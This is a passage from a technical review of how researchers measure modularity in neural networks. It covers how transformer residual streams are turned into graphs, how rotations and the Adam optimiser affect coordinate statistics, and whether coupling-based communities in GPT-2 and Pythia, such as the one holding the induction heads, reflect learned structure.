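To find out whether the clusters had taken on different tasks, they switched off one cluster at a time, or all but one. In the image classifier, some clusters were responsible for particular kinds of image, including one that was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But clusters also specialised in a network without the modularity training. In a version of the language model Gemma that they trained on chemistry questions, they found hardly any specialisation by topic with or without the modularity training, and the modular version performed worse.

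The one benefit of the modularity training was that the image classifier needed fewer parameters to recognise a given kind of image. Golechha and colleagues removed connections until only those needed for that kind of image remained, and the ordinary network kept 61% more parameters, on average, than the modular one. The connections between clusters made up only 0.4% of all parameters, so removing them can't directly account for the difference. Modular weights may therefore make a network easier to take apart, even if the parts don't correspond to tasks that a person would recognise. A high clusterability score alone doesn't show a division of labour, since these networks reached very high scores with clusters that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

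### Deeper networks and skip connections

Filan and colleagues also tested six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. These are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. In their graphs, each node was a channel (the output of one filter across the image), and each edge's weight was the sum of the absolute filter weights between two channels. Every classifier was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

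| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 |

The number in the name of each VGG and ResNet model is its number of layers. In both families, the n-cut of the shuffled networks falls as the number of layers rises. Among the ResNets, it falls from 8.51 for ResNet-18 to 4.19 for ResNet-50. Shuffling destroys any learned pattern of connections between particular channels, so this trend must come from the architecture and the sizes of the weights. Such a trend would follow if extra layers make a network easier to cut into blocks. Training lowers the n-cut of ResNet-50 by only 0.06. This drop is dozens of times the standard deviation among its shuffled copies, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared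 with the difference between architectures.

The ResNet results are also harder to interpret because Filan and colleagues don't say how they treated skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output and so let information bypass those layers. Most skip connections have no weights, so a graph built only from filter weights would omit them and show the network as a simple chain of layers. Including them would link channels in distant layers and reduce the advantage of cutting the network into blocks. This choice could therefore substantially change both the n-cut and the gap between trained and shuffled networks. Transformers carry the same design further, and their residual stream distorts community detection in the opposite direction.

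## What does a shared residual stream do to the graph?

Every component of a transformer reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so researchers have to decide how to turn the stream into nodes and edges. They can make each of the stream's coordinates a node, which gives a coordinate graph, or leave the stream out and connect each component to every later one, which gives a component graph. The two graphs can describe the same model but have very different statistics, and both can mislead.

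### The coordinate graph

In GPT-2 small's coordinate graph, the nodes are the residual stream's 768 coordinates and the model's 37,008 components, which are the attention heads and neurons in all twelve layers. An edge joins a component to a coordinate if the component reads or writes that coordinate with a nonzero weight. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so each coordinate is a hub connected to every component, and the graph has about 28 million edges. No edge joins two components or two coordinates, so the graph has no triangles and its clustering coefficient is 0.

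Adding directions to the edges creates loops that the model doesn't have. If a neuron in layer 12 writes to coordinate 5 and a neuron in layer 1 reads coordinate 5, the graph contains a path from layer 12 back to layer 1. No signal can take that path within one pass, because layer 1 has already finished. Every component both reads and writes every coordinate, so reciprocity is 1 and the whole graph is strongly connected. Giving each coordinate a separate node at every layer removes these false loops.

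A more serious problem is that the model's computation doesn't determine the graph. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, with two writers and two readers. Writer 1 adds only to coordinate 1, which only reader 1 reads. Writer 2 and reader 2 share coordinate 2 in the same way. The graph is two separate chains of two edges each. If each chain is a community, all the edges lie inside communities, compared with an expected half under the configuration model, so Q is 0.5.

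Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes writer 1's output vector from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and writer 2's from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). Rotating the readers' input vectors in the same way keeps each reader's response to each writer the same, because the response depends on the dot product of their vectors. Reader 1 still gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from writer 1, and reader 2 still gets −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 from writer 1.

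The graph of absolute weights, however, now has an edge of 0.71 between every component and every coordinate. This is a complete bipartite graph, and no division of such a graph has a positive Q. Let α_c be the share of the coordinates that belong to community c, and β_c the share of the components. The fraction of edges inside c is α_cβ_c, while the configuration model expects the square of (α_c + β_c)/2, so

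Q = Σ_c [α_cβ_c − (α_c + β_c)²/4] = −¼ Σ_c (α_c − β_c)² ≤ 0

Smaller rotations give intermediate values of Q, such as 0.35 for the original two communities at 10 degrees. The same model can therefore look clearly modular or not modular at all, depending on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect its output. This happens because the graph ignores the signs of the weights. After the rotation, writer 1 has two routes to reader 2, one through each coordinate. Their effects cancel, but the graph includes both as connections. Squaring the weights doesn't help, because Q is still 0 at 45 degrees.

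### When a rotation changes nothing

Real transformers normalise the stream before each read, so a rotation is harmless only if it is compatible with the normalisation. Many current models use RMS normalisation, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation doesn't change this value because it preserves the vector's length.

Most of these models then multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain, and the effect of this step depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the gain is 2 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, so that (1, 0) becomes (2, 0). Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees, applying the gains and rotating back gives (1.5, −0.5) instead. Multiplying the gains into the weights of the components that read the stream removes this dependence from the normalisation step, leaving plain RMS normalisation.

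Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that any rotation of the stream then leaves the model's output unchanged, if one applies the rotation to everything that writes to the stream and undoes it in everything that reads from the stream. *ARO* (2026) emphasises that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation.

GPT-2 and other older models use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. An arbitrary rotation would move this direction and change the model's output. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by building the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream. This leaves only RMS normalisation, so GPT-2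 has an exactly equivalent version that one can rotate freely.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a 200-million-parameter language model with RMS normalisation and a single gain for all coordinates. Random rotations changed the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, much less than retraining it from a different random start.

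Rotation can also be used to shrink a model. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that some coordinates matter very little, then delete those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. Even the number of nodes in a coordinate graph can therefore change substantially with little effect on what the model does.

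### Do trained models prefer certain coordinates?

Training might still favour particular coordinates, even though the architecture allows any rotation. If it does, we could learn something about the trained model from the coordinate graph. Researchers call these preferred coordinates a privileged basis.

There is good evidence that the residual stream has a privileged basis. In large transformers, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues studied a stream of 1,280 coordinates and found 20 to 60 with extreme values in a typical layer. If the model represented each feature of the text by a random direction, each coordinate would typically carry only about 3% of a feature's magnitude. After a random rotation, the values followed the bell curve expected without a privileged basis.

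Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, because the extreme values also appeared with RMS normalisation. They also considered rounding errors unlikely. They mainly suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that this scaling depends on the coordinates because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. Plain gradient descent and a newer algorithm called Muon don't depend on the coordinates in this way.

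Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model to the same loss with Adam and with a form of gradient descent. They measured excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises with the number of extreme values. It exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which is strong evidence that Adam causes these extreme values in a small model. The architecture matters too. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that architectural changes allow training with Adam with much smaller activations.

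It is less clear whether the preferred coordinates help the model. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well when their parameter space is randomly rotated. But Elhage and colleagues trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these models performed as well as ordinary ones. The two findings are compatible because the rotations Elhage and colleagues used left the weights that Adam updates in their usual coordinates. A model can therefore benefit from the coordinates of its weights without needing any particular coordinates for the stream.

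Extreme values also don't show that the other coordinates mean anything. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this by comparing the coordinates of independently trained models. They recorded each coordinate's activity while the models processed 627 sentences, matched every coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, and measured how well the pairs correlated on sentences not used for matching. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates did better in all 12 pairs of models, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. The best rotation the researchers could find did far better than either.

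*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives further evidence that the choice of directions is mostly free. Two models the size of GPT-2 small, trained from different random starts, represented the same concepts in directions about as unrelated as random ones. Oskin also inserted fixed rotations partway through the stream, and 25 training runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality.

Part of the information in a coordinate graph of a trained model is thus about the training algorithm. Comparing the model with an untrained copy doesn't remove this part. In de Varda and colleagues' tests, the average advantage of the original coordinates over rotated ones rose from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, so one could easily mistake an effect of Adam for something the model learned from text. A better check is to rotate the stream at random and recompute the statistic. If the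 value changes, it depends on the coordinates and not only on what the model computes.

### Making the coordinates matter

Researchers could also look for better coordinates after training. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes a method meant to find coordinates in which features interact sparsely. The method worked on small networks for modular arithmetic and image recognition, but brought no substantial improvement on language models.

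Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead built the preference into training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training.

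A strict limit on nonzero weights ties the model to its coordinates because a rotation makes zero weights nonzero. In the example with two writers and two readers, half of the eight weights are zero before the rotation and none are afterwards. The limit therefore rules out almost every rotation except those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, and these don't change a graph of absolute weights. Gao and colleagues chose RMS normalisation because subtracting an average would make zeros in the stream nonzero. RMS normalisation also let them multiply the gains into the weights without adding any nonzero ones.

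They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well. A circuit's nodes were individual neurons, channels inside attention heads, and reads from and writes to single coordinates of the residual stream, and its edges were the nonzero weights between them. They treated reads and writes in different layers as separate nodes, which avoids the false loops described above.

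The circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit for closing strings needs only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single ones from double ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal. Freezing everything outside the circuits at its average activity preserved performance on the tasks, but removing just the circuits severely damaged it.

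An edge count depends on the coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, the same function uses four edges before the rotation and eight after it. Part of the sixteenfold difference may therefore arise because the ordinary model's coordinates suit its computation badly, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that sparse models do the tasks in a simpler way.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later tested single weights in these models. They removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to describe the contexts in which the removal mattered. They counted a weight as interpretable if the description reliably held on new text. In a sparse model by Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Those two models were trained on different kinds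 of text, but when a sparse and an ordinary model shared the same architecture and training text, the sparse one still scored higher, at 9.6% compared with 1.5%.

A coordinate graph is therefore much more meaningful for a weight-sparse transformer than for an ordinary one. Some of its statistics still reflect the design rather than learning. Gao and colleagues chose the share of nonzero weights in each matrix and usually guaranteed each neuron at least four, which set the graph's density and lowest possible degree, while training determined which weights were nonzero. The main drawback is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

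### The component graph

The component graph does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because its edges can be defined by the dot products between what one component writes and what another reads, which a rotation leaves unchanged. In the example with two writers and two readers, the graph has one edge from writer 1 to reader 1 and one from writer 2 to reader 2, and Q is 0.5 before and after the rotation.

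In a real model, these dot products are almost never exactly zero, so every component connects to every later component. Heads in the same layer can't receive one another's output, so only heads in different layers connect. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads each, or 9,504 connected pairs. If each pair gets an undirected edge of weight 1, the result is a complete multipartite graph, in which each node connects to every node outside its own layer and to none inside it.

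No division of this graph into communities has a Q above 0. Suppose there are L layers of n heads. Each head has degree (L − 1)n, and the degrees add up to 2m = L(L − 1)n². Let a_cl be the number of heads from layer l in community c, and let s_c be the size of the community, which is the sum of a_cl over all layers. The A terms of the modularity formula count every ordered pair of heads in c except those from the same layer, which makes s_c² − Σ_l a_cl². The chance terms add up to s_c²(L − 1)²n²/2m = s_c²(L − 1)/L. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

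s_c²/L − Σ_l a_cl²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of L numbers is at most L times the sum of their squares, so s_c² ≤ L Σ_l a_cl². Every community therefore contributes zero or a negative amount to Q, so Q is also zero or negative. Q is zero only if each community contains the same number of heads from every layer.

Bolla, Bullins and colleagues (2013), in *When the largest eigenvalue of the modularity and normalized modularity matrix is zero*, proved a more general result that also covers layers of different sizes, and it applies to GPT-2 with its neurons included. The neurons in a layer also read what that layer's heads have written, so heads and neurons count as separate layers, 24 in all. Some models run heads and neurons in parallel, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* notes, so neither can read the other's output within a layer. This merges each layer's heads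 and neurons into one group, but the graph is still complete multipartite.

The table compares the component graph with the strictly layered network of 12 equal layers from the previous section. All edges have the same weight, and each parallel group contains a third of every layer. The first two columns of values ignore edge direction, and the last includes it.

| Division | Strictly layered network | Component graph | Component graph, directed |
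| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two halves of six layers | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Three blocks of four layers | 0.48 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Each layer separately | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Three parallel groups | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore edge direction, the two architectures bias modularity in opposite ways. The configuration model underestimates the number of connections within a block of layers in a strictly layered network, but overestimates it in the component graph because it also assigns expected edges between components in the same layer, which are not connected.

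Edge direction matters more here than in a strictly layered network. Splitting the component graph into early and late layers gives a positive directed Q. Heads in the first layer have 132 outgoing edges and no incoming ones, and heads in the last layer have the reverse. The directed configuration model therefore predicts that most edges run from the early half to the late half, and it predicts more of these edges than the graph actually has. A directed Q of up to 0.10 in such a graph may reflect only the order of the layers.

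The bias also affects which learned groups are detectable. In the undirected graph, weights inside the three blocks of layers must be more than a third larger than those between them before the blocks have a positive Q. Parallel groups have a positive Q whenever the weights inside them are larger than those between them, and their Q reaches 0.27, as in the layered network, when the inside weights are three times as large. Ordinary modularity is therefore a reasonable way to look for pathways that run through the whole transformer, but it can miss groups concentrated in a few neighbouring layers, and it never favours a group of heads from a single layer.

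The component graph's other statistics are also largely fixed. In the undirected graph of 144 heads, every head has a degree of 132, the clustering coefficient is 0.92 and the average shortest path is 1.08 steps long. A random graph with the same number of nodes and edges has almost the same clustering and path length, so small-worldness is about 1. These values would all be the same for an untrained copy of GPT-2.

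### Weights and cut-offs

If a component graph has communities when edge direction is ignored, they must come from differences between edge weights or from the removal of weak edges. The weights can reflect what the model learned, and are usually coupling coefficients, which measure how strongly one component reads the directions that another writes. Removing weak edges is riskier because it can turn tiny differences in weight into strong communities.

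Suppose heads a and b are in one layer and heads c and d are in the next. The edges from a to c and from b to d have a weight of 0.11, and the other two have a weight of 0.10. With all four edges, dividing the heads into communities {a, c} and {b, d} gives a Q of only 0.02. Removing every edge below 0.105 and ignoring the remaining weights leaves two separate pairs and raises Q to 0.5.

McDiarmid and Skerman (2023), in *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero*, show that removing a single edge from a complete bipartite graph makes its highest Q positive, unless one side has only one node. The change is small if most edges remain, because removing a fraction f of the edges changes the highest Q by less than 2f. Removing 1% of the 9,504 edges between heads could therefore raise it from 0 to at most 0.02. The bound isn't useful when researchers keep only the strongest 5% of edges.

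Even random weights would produce communities after thresholding. McDiarmid and Skerman cite a result that a random graph's highest modularity, Q, is roughly proportional to one over the square root of its average degree. Keeping 20% of the edges between GPT-2's heads gives an average degree of 26.4, and keeping 5% gives 6.6. If the remaining edges were random, the stricter cut-off would roughly double Q without any learned structure.

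The cut-off can reverse the bias. If heads couple most strongly with those in the next layer, removing weak edges leaves a nearly strictly layered network, and blocks of neighbouring layers score highly again. Rewiring that keeps only the degree of each head would not correct for this, because it could replace short edges with long ones. A fairer baseline would also keep the number of surviving edges between each pair of layers, as the null model of Narimanzadeh and colleagues does. This would remove the blocks' advantage, but it would also remove any real tendency of whole layers to group together.

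## Can communities be found from the weights that read and write the stream?

Communities in a transformer's component graph must come from differences in connection strength, which researchers can estimate without running the model. Each component reads from and writes to certain directions of the residual stream, and one component can directly affect another only if the directions it writes to overlap with those the other reads from. Wang measured this overlap throughout seven language models, searched for communities among the attention heads, and disabled one community to see which ability the model lost.

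### The coupling coefficient

Suppose W is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream and R is the matrix with which a later component reads from it. The coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product RW describes what passes from the writer to the reader, and dividing by the two norms removes the overall size of the weights. C is 0 if the reader picks up nothing that the writer adds, and it can't exceed 1.

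For two neurons, W and R are single vectors, and C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. In a two-dimensional stream, a neuron that writes along (1, 0) has a C of 1 with a neuron that reads along (1, 0) and a C of 0 with one that reads along (0, 1). If the reading direction is halfway between those two, C is 0.71 and C² is 0.5.

Heads use many directions at once, with different strengths. Suppose a writer has a strength of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, while a reader has strengths of 3 and 1. The product has strengths of 6 and 1, so C² = (36 + 1)/(10 × 5) = 0.74. Rotating the writer by 90 degrees aligns its strong direction with the reader's weak one, and C² falls to (9 + 4)/50 = 0.26.

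Wang proves that C² is always a weighted average of squared cosines:

C² = Σₖₗ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared strength in its k-th direction, qₗ is the same share for the writer's l-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between those directions. In the example, the reader's shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the writer's are 0.8 and 0.2, which again gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

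Rotating the whole stream doesn't change C. A rotation matrix Q turns W into QW and R into RQᵀ, so the product is still RQᵀQW = RW, and the norms stay the same.

Rotating only one of the two components does change C, and the average of C² over random rotations gives a chance level. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a stream with d dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed direction. C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so its expected value is also 1/d, whatever the strengths. In the two-dimensional example, C² is 0.74 before the 90-degree turn and 0.26 after it, and the average is 0.5. In GPT-2 small, the chance level of C² is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

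The strengths do affect how widely C² varies around this level. Its variance under random rotation is

2 (Σₖ pₖ² − 1/d)(Σₗ qₗ² − 1/d) / [(d − 1)(d + 2)]

and dividing C² − 1/d by the square root of this gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations from chance. In the example the standard deviation is 0.17, so even 0.74 is only 1.4 standard deviations above chance. If a writer is equally strong in every direction of the stream, the variance is zero and C² is always 1/d, even if the reader picks up everything. A high C therefore indicates selective alignment, not just a lot of overlap.

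### Induction heads and narrow channels

Elhage and colleagues introduced this measure for pairs of heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where they called it the composition score. One head's output can enter a later head's queries, keys or values, so each pair has three scores. In a small model with two layers and no MLPs, the scores stood out between one head in the first layer and the keys of several heads in the second. These second-layer heads are now called induction heads. (A software bug had hidden some of the other connections. The corrected scores show that two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head.)

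An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text mentions "Greta Lund" and later contains "Greta" again. An earlier head, called a previous-token head, has added information about the first "Greta" to the stream at "Lund". The induction head reads this into its key at "Lund". At the second "Greta", its query matches that key, so the head attends to "Lund" and raises the probability that "Lund" comes next. This also works for repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't predict from ordinary knowledge of language.

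The score was less useful in larger models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split each head's matrix into 64 components, each with one reading direction and one writing direction, and scored the components separately. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce a later head's attention to a name that has already appeared twice, so that the later head copies a different name. In one of these heads, a single component scored five standard deviations above the head's average component. Removing the highest-scoring component from one of these heads generally weakened the effect by 7 to 14%. They found such one- or two-dimensional channels into queries and values but not into keys.

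A single C² score for two heads can miss a narrow channel between them. Suppose a writer and a reader each spread their strength equally over 64 directions, share exactly one of them, and are otherwise at right angles. C² is then 1/64 × 1/64 = 0.00024, less than a fifth of the chance level. The pair would have a z-score of about −40, even though the direction they share is a perfect one-dimensional channel.

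### Mapping whole models

Wang computed C for the heads, neurons, embeddings and output matrices of three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Averaged over queries, keys and values, 70 to 89% of each model's head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. In GPT-2 small, 55% of the couplings into keys were more than two standard deviations above chance and 34% were more than two below. For values, the figures were 25% and 65%. Wang calls the low-scoring pairs "avoidant", but the calculation above shows that a low score doesn't rule out a narrow channel.

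These departures from chance come from training. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, only about 4% of couplings were outside the range expected by chance. In Pythia-160m, after 1,000 training steps, 61% of couplings into keys were above that range and none were below it. Couplings below the range appeared later in training.

However, a score far from chance may not indicate a special relationship between two heads. If training leads many components to use the same few directions, they will all couple strongly with one another. On average, 47% of GPT-2 small's candidate connections between heads were significantly above chance, far too many for a useful graph. Wang therefore compared each coupling with others of the same kind and layer separation, such as all couplings into keys between heads three layers apart. Wang used the median as the centre of each group and measured spread with a statistic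 that extreme values hardly affect. The threshold was intended to keep false positives to at most 5% of the selected edges, assuming that unusual couplings are rare and the rest roughly follow a bell curve.

This left 1,051 of 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%. The candidates are the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each counted three times, once for queries, once for keys and once for values. Measuring spread with the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead would remove 61% of the selected edges.

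Comparing couplings only at the same separation also corrects for any general tendency of neighbouring layers to couple strongly, which could otherwise produce blocks of layers. But an edge then means only that a coupling is strong for its distance. Wang describes communication between heads as long-range, partly because the share of linked pairs rises from 6.4% in adjacent layers to 12.5% in layers eleven apart. The linked pairs in distant layers may still be coupled more weakly than many unlinked pairs in neighbouring layers.

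### Five communities in GPT-2 small

To find communities, Wang linked two heads if at least one of their three couplings had been selected, and weighted the link by the number selected. The resulting graph has 717 links among 133 heads, and the other 11 heads have no links. The Louvain method divided the 133 heads into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19, with a modularity of 0.283, ignoring link directions and using the usual configuration model as the baseline.

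That is about what one would expect from a random graph. Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006), in *When are networks truly modular?*, estimated the highest modularity of a random graph with N nodes and connection probability p as

Q ≈ 0.97 √[(1 − p)/(pN)]

and *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018) later proved that this has the right growth rate, up to constant factors. With 133 nodes and 717 links, p is 0.082 and the formula gives a Q of 0.28. The calculation behind the formula also predicts five communities.

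The estimate is rough, particularly for such a small graph. It ignores the weights of the links, and including Wang's weights, placed at random, raises it to about 0.30. Unevenly distributed links lower it. According to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, the modularity of random graphs is proportional to the average of the square roots of the degrees, divided by the average degree. If half the heads had 2 links and half had 20, the expected Q would be about 11% lower than if all had 11. Louvain may also miss the best division of a random graph, which would lower the Q expected by chance.

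To test the modularity score, Q, one could randomly rewire the graph many times, ideally keeping the number of links between each pair of layers, and run Louvain on each copy. Wang gives no random baseline for Q, with or without this layer constraint. Until someone compares GPT-2's graph with rewired copies, as Therianos did for the fly larva's brain, a modularity of 0.283 is not evidence that GPT-2's heads form communities.

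The division is fairly stable across random seeds. Nine of ten runs gave five communities and the other gave six, with Q between 0.264 and 0.285. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 between the first run and the others and was never below 0.67. This would be stronger evidence with the corresponding figure for random graphs.

Every community covers at least eight of the twelve layers, unlike the blocks of consecutive layers that appear in strictly layered networks. But this spread is weak evidence that training produced pathways through the model, because a random set of 19 heads, the size of the smallest community, would include heads from about ten layers. Ordinary modularity also penalises groups concentrated in a few layers of a component graph.

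Ignoring direction also makes the communities harder to interpret. Most heads in the first two layers write output that many later heads can read, and most heads in the middle and later layers can read from many earlier ones. A community could therefore consist of a few widely read heads and their readers, with little communication among the readers.

The location of the induction heads is the best sign that the division is meaningful. Wang identified the five strongest by their behaviour, and all five were in the same 30-head community in every run. Five heads picked at random from the 133 would all share a community about once in 440 times. A simple explanation for the grouping is that the same previous-token head, in layer 4, has the strongest coupling into the keys of all five.

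### Disabling the community with the induction heads

Wang then tested whether GPT-2 small needs this community to copy. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The intact model's prediction loss fell from about 12.6 in the first half to 0.2 in the second, and the difference measures how well it copies from its input. Wang disabled a head by replacing the information it had gathered with its average value, so the head's output no longer depended on the text.

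Disabling all 30 heads in the community removed 94.7% of the copying. Disabling five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. Disabling only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so other heads in the community also matter for copying.

It is less clear how many of the 30 heads contribute. Disabling the 25 that aren't induction heads destroyed 72.9%, compared with 2.8% for matched random sets. But those 25 include the previous-token head, already known to be part of the mechanism. Disabling the other 24 destroyed only 13.5%, while one of their five random control sets reached 36.1%. Disabling the previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9%. The previous-token head and the other 24 clearly back each other up, since their separate effects are much smaller than their joint effect. But Wang didn't disable the five induction heads and the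 previous-token head together, so the contribution of the other 24 to the 94.7% is unknown.

The table shows the same test in six models. The last two columns give medians for five random sets of the same size as the community. One kind of set also matches its number of heads in each layer, as far as possible, and the other contains only heads from outside it. (The figures for GPT-2 small come from new random sets.)

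| Model | Heads in community | Copying destroyed by disabling community | Five induction heads | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 60.8% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 3.6% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 63.7% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
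| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 41.3% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest result. Its five strongest induction heads have little effect on their own, but the other 42 heads in their community account for 75.4% of the copying. GPT-Neo gives no useful evidence because ablating random sets of heads does almost as much damage as ablating the community, and Wang treats this result as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads and over half the heads in 17 layers, so half of each layer-matched set had to come from the community. Heads from outside the community had little effect, but they can't match its distribution over the layers. It is also hard to call such a large group a specialised community.

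All these tests use a community chosen because it contained most of the induction heads. Nobody has shown what the other four communities in GPT-2 small do. Comparing the community with a simpler set, such as the induction heads and the 25 heads that couple most strongly to them, would also help. If that set worked equally well, the couplings would be useful but the community detection would add nothing.

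Wang ran this kind of test on neurons. Disabling the 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 small that couple most strongly to the induction heads reduced copying by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. This is good evidence that couplings can identify relevant components, and it doesn't depend on communities.

In another experiment, Wang combined the couplings of all heads to find directions in the stream that many heads share, then deleted the two most closely related to token position. This destroyed 82 to 96% of the copying in six models. The loss on ordinary text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in the Pythia models. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8, so the Pythia models could barely predict text after the deletion, and it is unsurprising that they also lost most of their copying ability.

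### Possible channels and actual traffic

A coupling computed from weights shows that a channel is possible, but not that the model uses it. The writing component may rarely be active when the reading component could respond, or other components may cancel what it writes. Wang states this limitation, as do Li and colleagues for their structural connectivity, which uses similar matrix products without dividing by the norms.

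There is some evidence that couplings between neurons are actually used. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons with a coupling of at least 0.5, whereas random directions would produce practically none. On ordinary text, the activity of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But correlation doesn't prove that one neuron drives the other. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) addresses the causal question more directly, with methods for finding the low-dimensional signals that cause heads to attend to particular tokens.

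### Measuring overlap without strengths

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the overlap. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that C gives most weight to the strongest directions and can change substantially when software simplifies the weights before analysis. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strengths. It matches up the directions that two heads use and adds the squared cosines between them. Scores in GPT-2 small range from 0 to 64, with about 64²/768 = 5.3 expected by chance. But strengths may be worth including, because a direction that a reader barely uses can't carry much information to it.

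The two measures rank couplings similarly over all pairs of heads, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that fall comes from the selection itself, since a pair can enter this group by scoring highly on only one measure. Still, a graph that keeps only the strongest few per cent of couplings could be quite different under the projection kernel, and so could its communities.

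Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well each measure picks out 36 heads in GPT-2 small that have known roles, mostly in a task that involves choosing the right name. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel scored 0.395 on average and C scored 0.265. The projection kernel also did better in two other small models. The researchers' diagram of the strongest connections showed a hub in layer 4, a head that mostly attends to its own position, but they didn't look for communities.

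They also compared heads by the directions they share, for example by how much two heads' queries read from the same part of the stream. Heads with the same known role tended to overlap more, but the measure was far from reliable at identifying such pairs. Unlike coupling, this comparison can connect two heads in the same layer, much as Winding and colleagues' method could group larval neurons that had no synapses between them.

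## Do graphs built from activity avoid these problems?

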